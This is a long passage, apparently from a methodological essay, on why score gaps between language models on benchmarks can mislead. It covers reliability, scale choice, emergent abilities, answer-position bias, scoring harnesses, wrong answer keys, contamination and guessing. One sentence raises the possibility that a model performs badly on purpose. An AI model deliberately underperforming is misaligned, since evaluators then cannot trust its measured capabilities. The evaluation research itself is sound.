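If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the reliability of the gap between their scores is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, so half the variation in the gaps is noise. Subtracting one score from the other removes the real variation that the tests share, which is most of it, but leaves the errors from both. With a correlation of 0.73, the median that Epoch AI reported between rankings on its benchmarks, the reliability would still be only about 0.63.

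A gap can be real even when its reliability is low. If one test is harder by the same amount for every model, the gap is real but its reliability is zero, because the models do not truly differ in it. A low value from the formula is a reason not to rank models by their gaps or treat the model with the biggest gap as a special case. Such a model is hardest to find with two tests of closely related abilities, because their high correlation leaves little real difference between the models' gaps.

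### Tests that separate models unequally

In the 1970s the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman described a related mistake in research on schizophrenia. Patients did worse than other people on most tests, and researchers took the biggest shortfall as a sign of a specific deficit. But tests differ in discriminating power, which is how sharply they separate strong from weak test-takers. The shortfall will be bigger on a test with more discriminating power, even if the patients are equally impaired at everything.

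The same illusion can occur with language models. Suppose two models differ by one unit of a single ability that all benchmarks draw on. On a benchmark that discriminates weakly between ability levels (a = 0.5 in the item response formula), with difficulty midway between their abilities, they would score about 44% and 56%. On a benchmark of the same difficulty that discriminates strongly (a = 2), they would score about 27% and 73%. The gap grows from 12 points to 46, and if the second benchmark tested planning, the weaker model would seem to have a planning problem.

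Very easy and very hard tests hardly separate models. Suppose models P and Q both score 99% on a spelling test, but P scores 60% and Q scores 80% on a proof-writing test. These scores don't show that the models differ in proof-writing but not in language, because P and Q might also have scored differently on a spelling test with harder words.

The Chapmans dealt with this by matching the tests beforehand, choosing items so that both tests had similar difficulty, spread and reliability in a reference group. An evaluator could do the same with the item results of a few dozen other models. If P still trailed further on one matched test than on the other, unequal discriminating power would be a poor explanation. However, the match may not hold for models far stronger than those in the reference group.

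The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises this problem for two well-known measures of AI progress. One is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The other, from the research organisation METR, is the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Both appear to show progress speeding up in 2024.

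In Epoch's index, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's task set includes both very short software actions and longer projects, and the longer projects probably separate models more sharply because a model has to get many short actions right in a row. Steady improvement could therefore have looked like acceleration once models reached the sharper tests. Epoch's statistical model estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models, but the essay notes that this correction assumes a curve of the same basic shape for every benchmark. The essay calls its own evidence far from conclusive. The acceleration could also be real, since models trained to reason at length before answering arrived at about the same time.

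### Gaps that depend on the scale

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus pointed out in 1978 that some differences between differences vanish when the scale changes. Suppose a new version of a model improves from 50% to 70% on one task and from 90% to 96% on another.

| Scale | First task (50% to 70%) | Second task (90% to 96%) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 20 | 6 |
| Increase in log-odds | 0.85 | 0.98 |
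| Share of errors removed | 40% | 60% |

The model improved almost equally on the two tasks, and slightly more on the second, when the gains are measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). In percentage points it improved far more on the first task, so an observer using that scale might infer that the new version had gained an ability that only the first task needs.

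The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points matter to someone who pays for each correct answer, and the share of errors removed matters to someone who has to deal with the wrong ones. For claims about ability, the scale should reflect how ability produces scores, which is usually unknown. Log-odds are the natural choice if the logistic curve of item response theory is right, but other curves can fit benchmark results just as well, according to the y-axis essay. Without an assumption about the curve's shape, the scores show which of two models is more able but not by how much.

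A reversal is safer in this respect. If P is truly ahead on one test and Q on the other, stretching either scale won't change that, which is why psychologists have valued double dissociations so highly. The 14-point difference of differences between P and Q is statistically significant, but its size depends on the scale. The reversal would not have that problem, but 200 items were too few to establish it.

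### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about scale in AI concerns gaps between small and large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's graphs, performance stays near chance as models grow and then rises steeply. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a common measure of a model's size.) Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise, so the larger ones seemed to have acquired something new.

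In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a duller explanation. Many of the tasks used exact match, a scoring rule that gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of getting all L steps right is

P(exact match) = p^L

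With five steps, raising the per-step accuracy p from 0.80 to 0.95 raises exact match from 0.33 to 0.77, a gain about three times as large. At p = 0.5, exact match would be 3%, which might well come out as zero on a small test.

The same arithmetic can create a false sign of a special ability when two models of any size are compared on different tests. A model with per-step accuracy of 0.80 trails one with 0.95 by 15 points on one-step problems and by 44 on five-step problems, and an observer could easily conclude that the weaker model is poor at planning. Converting the scores to log-odds would not remove the discrepancy, because the gap would be 1.56 on the short problems and 1.95 on the long ones. Taking the fifth root of the five-step scores would remove it, but only someone who knew how the test combined its steps would think to do that.

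Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. They kept the models' answers but scored them by the number of wrong symbols instead of requiring a perfect answer, and the sudden improvement became gradual. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact match or a similar all-or-nothing rule for multiple-choice questions.

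Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match could make steady gains look like emergence. They found that small models were getting better at predicting the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because it did not account for why the quality of intermediate steps also rose above chance.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to replacing exact match with partial credit for each correct digit. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000, so partial credit may reward answers that merely look right. They also note that scores on some tasks, such as naming chemical elements, still jumped when models received partial credit. The objection to counting digits has some force, but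 it supports exact match more as a measure of useful work than as evidence of a new ability. A calculator that gets each digit right 80% of the time is useless, and raising that to 99.9% would make it very useful without giving it a new kind of ability.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is a stronger reply. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at about 25% until the loss fell to roughly 2.2, and then began to rise. The probability that the models gave to the correct option followed the same pattern, although this measure has no all-or-nothing threshold. The Brier score, another continuous measure, started improving earlier, but Du and colleagues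 argue that it can improve without any progress on the task. As the loss fell below 2.2, performance climbed gradually. These results are good evidence that some abilities begin to appear at a particular loss, but weaker evidence that they appear all at once.

Some of the apparent suddenness may come from comparing only one training run at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained small models on addition many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums than those in training and one that mostly could not. A curve through single runs looks smooth if the runs all come from one group and abrupt if they switch groups.

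Berti and colleagues report that in experiments of this kind by Zhao and colleagues, a model's chance of being in the successful group rose smoothly with its size. The two groups remained distinct under continuous measures, so the jump was real for an individual model even though the odds of it changed gradually. The standard errors for P and Q leave out this source of error because they apply only to these two particular models, and a second training run of P might have produced a noticeably different one.

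Berti and colleagues also describe work by Sun and Wang, who analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve. This does not rule out jumps within a family of models, because averaging over so many differently trained models could blur sudden changes that happen at different sizes in different families.

Other researchers have looked for sudden changes without using a pass mark. According to the survey by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found sharp transitions in how much of the biographies models learned, as measured by the models' prediction error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in continuous measures such as word length and vocabulary. The biography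 result is better evidence about ability, because a model's vocabulary can change without the model getting better at any task.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that, before claiming a new emergent ability, researchers use a continuous score where possible, separate easy items from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look inside the model for measures of progress that change before the visible jump.

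David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that a performance curve of any shape cannot establish whether an ability is emergent. They hold, and Berti and colleagues agree, that an ability is emergent only if the model's internal workings have reorganised so that a simpler description of them explains the behaviour. Wei and colleagues had listed 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues say that nobody has tested most of them against this standard.

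## Gaps produced by answer format, scoring and test data

Adding more items would not remove a bias that all the items share. If the scheduling puzzles are multiple choice and Q tends to pick the option that the test's writers most often made correct, its lead will return on every new batch of puzzles. Such a lead is an artefact, a feature of the scores produced by the test or its scoring rather than by the ability under study.

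Artefacts often leave a trace in the results for individual items, and each has its own check.

| Source of the gap | Trace | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for certain answers | Success depends on which answer is correct | Move the correct answer to other positions and labels |
| Scoring by option label or option text | Different items come out right under the two methods | Score the same questions both ways |
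| Implementation choices | Empty or unreadable answers, scores below chance | Read the raw outputs and rescore them |
| Wrong answer keys | Stronger models miss an item more often than weaker ones | Ask experts to review the item |
| Test items seen in training | The model writes out items that were not in its prompt | Compare with fresh items, using a clean model as a baseline |
| Translation | Models rank differently on a test written in the target language | Use such a test, in the same answer format |

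### A preference for certain answers

Two variants of the small open model Mistral 7B, CPO and RDPO, differ by only 17 correct answers on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. On one task, which asks for the funniest edit of a name, they differ by four correct answers out of 250. But CPO scores about 30 points higher on the items of that task where the correct answer is A, and RDPO scores about 35 points higher where it is C.

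Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for patterns of this kind among 1,348 models from a public leaderboard. They used a latent space item response model, which gives the log-odds that model m solves item i as

log-odds = θₘ + βᵢ − ‖zₘ − wᵢ‖

Here θₘ is the model's overall level and βᵢ is the item's easiness. The last term is the distance between the model's position zₘ and the item's position wᵢ on a two-dimensional map. If θₘ + βᵢ = 2, a model at distance 1 from the item has a 73% chance of solving it, and a model at distance 3 has a 27% chance. The distance term allows a model to be unusually good at one group of items and unusually bad at another, whereas without it the same items would be hardest for every model.

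Luo and colleagues fitted the map using only the right and wrong results, then labelled the items by task and correct answer. The 250 items of the Navigation task had split into two clusters, one containing the 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and the other the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". Someone who saw the clusters without the answer key might have mistaken them for two navigation skills.

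The cause is easier to see in Web of Lies, another yes-or-no task. The model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their scores of 49% and 51% are what a model would get by always answering "Yes" and always answering "No", respectively. A third model, calme, got more than 90% right in both groups.

Luo and colleagues measured the clustering by checking how often an item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task shared its correct answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means every neighbour shared the answer, the result was 0.96 for yes-or-no items, 0.89 for true-or-false items and 0.37 for items with lettered options.

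Clusters like these might form because models prefer certain answers, or because "No" items require different reasoning from "Yes" items. So Luo and colleagues also varied the scoring, using 18 models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks. Suppose the options are four animals and the correct one is "(B) bottlenose dolphin". Label scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to "(A)", "(B)" and so on, while text scoring compares those it gives to the animals' names. With the same prompt, clustering by correct answer was 0.06 higher under label scoring than under text scoring (95% interval 0.04 to 0.09), excluding one model that scored near chance. At least some of the clustering therefore came from the scoring method.

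A bias toward certain letters doesn't fully explain which answers the models chose. When Luo and colleagues reassigned the labels without moving the options, the models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same label in only 19%. Since the options stayed in the same order, the models may still have been biased toward certain positions.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes checking for position bias by repeating each question with the correct answer in every position. *ABCD* (2026) instead gives all the options the same label and has the model write out its choice in full. Counting how often a model chooses each letter can also help reveal the bias. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) scored an unremarkable 84% on 50 questions but chose D 22 times, and A and B only 8 times each.

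### Removing the preference from the scores

Luo and colleagues then added a term to their statistical model for how much better or worse each language model does when a particular answer is correct. Clustering among yes-or-no items fell from 0.96 to 0.37, or to 0.11 when the term could vary by task.

Removing this answer term from the scores changed the rankings substantially, moving the median model 61 places. A fine-tuned version of Phi-3-mini and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters had 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, although on 2,158 items only one of them was right. When the term was removed and every other estimate was left unchanged, Phi fell from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

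The corrected ranks may be no more accurate than the original ones, because they depend heavily on how the analyst defines a model's answer preference. When the answer term could differ between tasks, Phi ranked 615th and DeepSeek 229th. The correction can also remove the effect of real ability. Each model's answer terms must sum to zero over 41 possible answers, 17 of which are the numbers that answer one 250-item counting task. DeepSeek got 61% of that task right and Phi 39%, so part of DeepSeek's rise may reflect its counting ability.

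The experiment with different scoring methods gives another reason to doubt the correction. Before it was applied, the label-scored and text-scored rankings of 17 models had a correlation of 0.98. After it was applied, the correlation fell to 0.88. Text scoring has its own biases, but a correction that removed only label preference should have brought the two rankings closer together.

The models still had distinct profiles after the correction. In a separate test with 100 models, Luo and colleagues hid about a tenth of the results and predicted them from each model's overall level, the item's easiness, and the model's record with each answer in each task. Adding the map improved the predictions in all ten rounds, reducing the average error (log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332. Those three factors therefore don't fully explain why models differ in which items they solve. The remaining differences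 could reflect ability, but the map would also pick up any artefact that affects some items more than others.

### How a program reads the answer

A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model questions and scores its replies. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% on MMLU when it wrote out an answer and a program extracted the letter. It scored 21.1% on the same questions when the program compared the probabilities of the four letters at the start of the reply. Guessing would give about 25%, so the lower score is little evidence of what the model knows. In another experiment, the same saved outputs scored from 54.6% to 90.4% depending on which of three rules extracted the answers.

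*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems from an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark cut off every reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break in its preliminary reasoning, so its answers came out empty. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 points. When all the benchmarks used the same settings wherever possible, nine of the ten models moved at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

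Differences in scoring rules can make two tests of the same skill look like tests of different skills to someone who compares only the scores. Berriche and colleagues found two pairs of very similar tasks that ranked the models very differently, largely because the tasks in a pair differed in whether they gave partial credit or in how they treated alternative names for the correct answer.

Some of these examples involve mistakes, but reasonable choices can also affect scores. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran 12 models on 3,679 multiple-choice items under 26 defensible settings, which varied the option order, prompt format and scoring method. Across these settings, gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89%. The scoring method had the largest effect.

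Four of the 12 models came first under at least one setting, but two of them had 24 of the 26 wins, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 items. The other two won once each, by one item and three items.

Parupudi also compared neighbouring models on the leaderboard, using only the items whose results stayed the same for both models under all 26 settings. Every pair tied, so the original gaps came almost entirely from items whose results could change. However, items with stable results are likely to be very easy or very hard for both models, so they would hardly separate the models anyway. The ties show that the order of neighbouring models is fragile, but Parupudi does not claim that the models are equally capable.

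Models that use tools to work through a task as agents depend on even more software. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard set of tools and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own set.

Scoring errors are fairly easy to find if the model's replies were saved, because an evaluator can rescore them with a new marking rule. Changing the prompt or the tools requires new replies, so it is harder to tell which part of the change affected the score.

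### Wrong answer keys

The error rate in answer keys varies widely between benchmarks. While adapting English tests for Korean speech models, *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) corrected 1 of 1,000 answers in BBH but 134 of 1,000 in Web Questions, where many answers were out of date or too narrow. A perfect model could therefore score 13 points lower on Web Questions than on BBH and appear worse at facts than at reasoning.

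Answer-key errors spread evenly across a benchmark tend to shrink the gaps between models, because stronger models have more correct answers that can be marked wrong. Errors can create a gap if they are concentrated in one subject, or if one model gives the same wrong answers as the key.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys in 20,986 items that 114 models had answered. They gave each item's curve a ceiling d, the probability that an extremely able model would agree with the key:

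P(agrees with key) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

where c is the floor for very weak models and the other symbols are as in the earlier item response formula. They fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, agreement with the key falls as ability rises, and the key is probably wrong. A correctly marked item that is merely hard should still fit better with d = 1.

A language model judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys, but it based its verdicts on the opinions of several strong models, so the check shares some of the method's assumptions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had experts review items with unusual statistics and found that up to 84% were faulty. Disagreement between models and the key is a weaker sign of an error. Berriche and colleagues checked 998 items on which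 most models disagreed with the key, and an automated search of reference sources confirmed only 23.8% as errors.

Correcting answer keys changes model rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition, accepting corrected labels alongside the originals raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the ranking of 103 models changed little. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the old and corrected rankings of systems that turn questions into database queries.

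### Test items seen in training

Wrong answer keys can help to expose a model that has memorised the test, because a model that solves the problems is unlikely to reproduce the key's mistakes. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to judge which of two answers is better) that agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test items, or its developers may have tuned it to that kind of benchmark, but the results alone could not show which.

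Memorised text is more direct evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had no training as assistants, by giving them a few solved examples and one test question and letting them keep writing. Some reproduced other items from the same test. The paper counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original. By this standard, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, leaked 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9%, 0% and 0.8%, respectively.

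The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first place to last among the four models. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

The 16.6 points that ERNIE lost do not measure how much memorisation helped it, because it might have solved many of the leaked items anyway. The published figures imply that ERNIE answered about 97% of the unleaked OpenBookQA items correctly, close to its overall score of 98.6%. On GSM8K, it solved about 86% of the unleaked problems and 92% of the leaked ones. Either ERNIE is good at these tests, or it had also learned items that it did not reproduce word for word.

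New versions of the items would help settle this if they were equally hard. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks but only 68.0% of modified versions. Without results from a model known not to have trained on the original tasks, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the modified versions being harder.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used such a baseline when they compared results on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, even clean models did about 21 points worse on the paraphrases, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted a clean model's drop from every other model's. After this correction, models deliberately trained on the test items had an average advantage of 18.7 points on the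 original wording, while models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions had none.

The rankings of 47 public models on the original questions and on the paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997. The paraphrases and a set of newly written questions both indicated an unusual advantage in only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs. If contamination helped these models at all, it mostly helped them equally.

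This is good evidence about older models such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, but ERNIE shows that newer models can differ greatly in how much of a test they have memorised. The paraphrase check also misses models that trained on the paraphrases. Even when every model gains equally from having seen a test, comparing scores across two tasks can mislead. If all models had seen the word problems but none had seen the scheduling puzzles, P's 6-point gap could be an artefact even though the ranking on each test was right.

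Some contamination involves no copied items, so a search for copied text would not find it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a new question can draw on a source the model has read, or follow a template so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning.

### Translated tests

Developers often translate English benchmarks to test models in other languages. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, compared machine translations of MMLU with tests originally written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian or Lithuanian. They ran 29 models on seven pairs of tests. Translated MMLU and a set of Swedish entrance and professional exams put about 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order. Translated MMLU and SwedishFacts, a test of knowledge about Sweden, did so for only about 3 in 4.

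Strong models do well on most tests, so Thellmann and colleagues first predicted each model's score on the native test from its size and its reading comprehension in that language. They then checked whether adding the translated score improved the prediction. It clearly did for four of the seven pairs. For the Danish citizenship test and a small set of Estonian exam questions, the improvement depended on which models they included. For SwedishFacts, there was no significant improvement.

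A model that does well on Swedish MMLU but badly on SwedishFacts may lack local knowledge, or it may have had trouble with the format, since SwedishFacts was the only test that required written answers instead of multiple choice. The Danish citizenship test is multiple choice and almost entirely about local matters, and about nine in ten pairs of models ranked in the same order on it as on the translated test. That suggests local content alone need not change a ranking much. A multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts would help separate the two explanations. DeepL produced all the translations, and a different translator could change how hard the questions are.

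## Gaps between two ways of testing the same task

Comparing a model with itself avoids most of the problems described so far. Suppose P takes the same 200 scheduling puzzles twice. It solves 148 (74%) the first time, when it must answer at once, and 174 (87%) the second time, when it has room to write out its working. Neither the model nor the puzzles have changed, so Δθ drops out of Jo and Wilson's equation, leaving only the test conditions and random error. Test conditions are a nuisance when comparing two models, but here the evaluator wants to measure their effect, because having to answer at once may have held P back.

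If P solved 30 puzzles under one testing method that it missed under the other, and the reverse happened for only 4, the 13-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Random error would then be a poor explanation for the gap.

### What a success shows

A gap of this kind is the most direct evidence that a test missed an ability, because P has produced the timetables and nobody has to infer a hidden cause from a pattern of scores. Failure is weaker evidence, since another prompt might have worked or the model might have performed badly on purpose. Further testing can therefore raise the estimate of what P can do, but it cannot easily show that P cannot do something.

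The success has to meet three conditions:

- It must exceed chance. A lucky guess is very unlikely if P has to write out a whole timetable, but not if it picks one of four.
- The new conditions must not supply the answer. A hint can do this, and so can a list of options, because recognising a correct timetable is easier than constructing one. If P can use a scheduling program, the success belongs to P and the program together.
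- Any training between the two tests must not have taught P the skill.

An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score will also overestimate the gain, as will anyone who picks the largest gap in a table. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the prompt using half of the puzzles and score it on the other half.

### Demands unrelated to the ability

The reasoning comes from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, although they can't yet say the word. A test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Task demands differ from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while putting the sums into stories changes its task demands.

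Researchers had already found that language models do worse on more demanding tests. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether scores drop more for less capable models, as they do for younger children. They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in four areas, including grammar, for which they used the test described earlier.

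| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies between grids of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next, then measure the word's probability | Measure the word's probability directly |
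| Grammar | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. The Pythia family was the main exception, and the OLMo models showed little change on grammar. Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model on analogies and word prediction at ten points in its training, and both abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding tests. The model size or stage of training at which an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on the test.

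Guessing could explain part of this pattern. In one of the puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting wrong answer. A model guessing at random has an even chance of picking $1.50 over $3, but almost no chance of writing $1.50 when it isn't given the two options.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 10% of such puzzles and guesses the rest. It would score about 10% when writing the answer and 55% when choosing it, a gap of 2.4 in log-odds, the scale Hu and Frank used. A model that knows 80% would score about 80% and 90%, a gap of only 0.8. The gap would shrink even if the two models handled task demands equally well.

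The grammar results are better evidence, because both versions of that test offer two alternatives. Hu and Frank also asked each grammar question with the sentences in both orders, so a model that always chose the first sentence would score 50%.

Choosing an answer is not always easier than writing one. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models were better at producing answers than at selecting them, perhaps because the wrong options were designed to be tempting. Lettered options can also bring back the answer preferences described earlier. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that researchers rarely compare the two kinds of test directly, although they often treat results from one as evidence of general linguistic ability.

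*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) examined why language models fail at the n-back task, a memory test in which the test-taker says whether each item matches the one n places earlier. The worst model, Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, did not follow the rule for two or three places back even after seeing demonstrations. The researchers concluded that it had misunderstood the task rather than run out of memory. Gemma 2 27B could follow the rule after demonstrations, and Llama 3.1 70B could follow it from the instructions alone.

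*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) added a measure taken from inside the model to the two usual ones, asking the model about language and comparing probabilities. Models generally did worst when asked and best on the internal measure. The internal result is harder to interpret, because a model may contain information that it never uses in its answers.

Researchers can also deliberately add a demand to a task. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tests models on sentences alone and then on sentences combined with arithmetic. It keeps only the sentence types that a model interprets correctly at least 80% of the time without the arithmetic, so a lower score on the combined test would be hard to attribute to not knowing the grammar.

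### Guessing with several attempts

Evaluators often give a model k attempts at each question and count the question as solved if any of them succeeds. This measure is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a 0.25 chance of being right on each attempt, so its chance of being right at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76. If one correct answer in five counted as a pass, a model that knew nothing would seem to have hidden knowledge of 76% of the questions. If it had to be right all five times, it would pass only 0.1% of them.

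Suppose model Q knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 55% with one attempt and about 86% with the best of five, although the extra 31 points are all luck. An evaluator can correct for this by solving

best-of-five score = κ + 0.76(1 − κ)

for κ, the share of answers that Q knows, which comes to about 40%. But the correction assumes independent guesses. A model that chose B every time would stay near 25% however many attempts it had, provided the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters.

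Open-ended answers are harder to guess, but a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes pass@k as a direct test of whether a correct line of reasoning exists among a model's possible outputs. This description is too strong if the evaluator checks only the final answer.

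*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that allowing too many attempts rewards repeated guessing, and recommends between 2 and 32. That range may suit open-ended mathematics, but on multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing produces at least one correct answer 90% of the time in eight attempts and almost always in 32.

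*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives a more general rule, treating guessing as a moderate problem if it would earn a pass rate of 10% or more. Random guessing on four-option questions exceeds this threshold, with a 25% pass rate on the first attempt. The most severe rating also requires clear evidence that the model guessed or relied on superficial clues. An evaluator could read P's successful attempts to check whether the reasoning leads to the answer.

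### Different wordings of the same question

Rewording a question without changing its meaning changes the test conditions but gives the model no new information. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini change the structure or tone of questions from six benchmarks. They discarded rewrites that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. Two other models then had to agree that the meaning was unchanged, and a separate program checked that each version implied the other. People who reviewed 1,072 pairs from three of the benchmarks agreed with the automatic verdict about 97% of the time. The median question had between 7 and 10 wordings, depending on the benchmark.

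A question's accessibility, A, is the share of its wordings that the model answers correctly. Faghih and colleagues then calculate two averages over all questions:

Access@5 = average of 1 − (1 − A)⁵

Reliable@5 = average of A⁵

Access@5 is the chance that a model correctly answers at least one of five random wordings of a question, and Reliable@5 is the chance that it correctly answers all five. Two models with the same average accessibility can differ greatly on both measures. For example, model P might correctly answer 60% of the wordings of every question, while model Q correctly answers every wording of 60% of the questions and none of the others.

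| | Average accessibility | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Model Q | 60% | 60% | 60% |

P is better for someone who can check the answers and try again, and Q is better for someone who needs to rely on every answer. With two wordings instead of five, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average accessibility, so if two models have the same average, one model's lead on Access@2 equals its deficit on Reliable@2. The trade-off is less exact with five wordings, but a model that succeeds on many questions, with only a few wordings of each, still tends to gain on Access@5 and lose on Reliable@5.

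The reversals mentioned earlier affected 62 of the 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most 2 points, but most reversals were small. Both differences exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs, and both were statistically significant in 8 of those.

The largest reversal involved Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU. Their average accessibility was almost identical, but Llama-3 was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. The measures do not correct for lucky guesses, which are common on MMLU's four-option questions. Llama-3.1 might have been able to answer more questions, but only with some wordings, or its guesses might have varied more.

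A result from BFCL, which tests how well models call software tools, is harder to attribute to guessing. GPT-5.4-Mini led Qwen-3 1.7B by 9.6 points on Reliable@5 but trailed it by 6.8 points on Access@5. The much smaller Qwen model could make some correct calls that GPT-5.4-Mini missed, but only with certain wordings.

Faghih and colleagues also tested whether rewording a question changed a model's correctness more than repeating the question did. Four models answered seven wordings of each question, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed about correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the disagreement rate was 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeats. Repeating a single prompt would therefore underestimate a model's capability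 and make the model look more reliable than it is.

*Same Question, Different Answers*, which compared accuracy on the original wording with success in at least one, also reports strict accuracy, the share of questions a model answered correctly in every wording. The study tested 13 models on four benchmarks. These are some of the results on TruthfulQA and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

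| Model and benchmark | Every wording | Original wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 40.2% | 56.6% | 72.2% |
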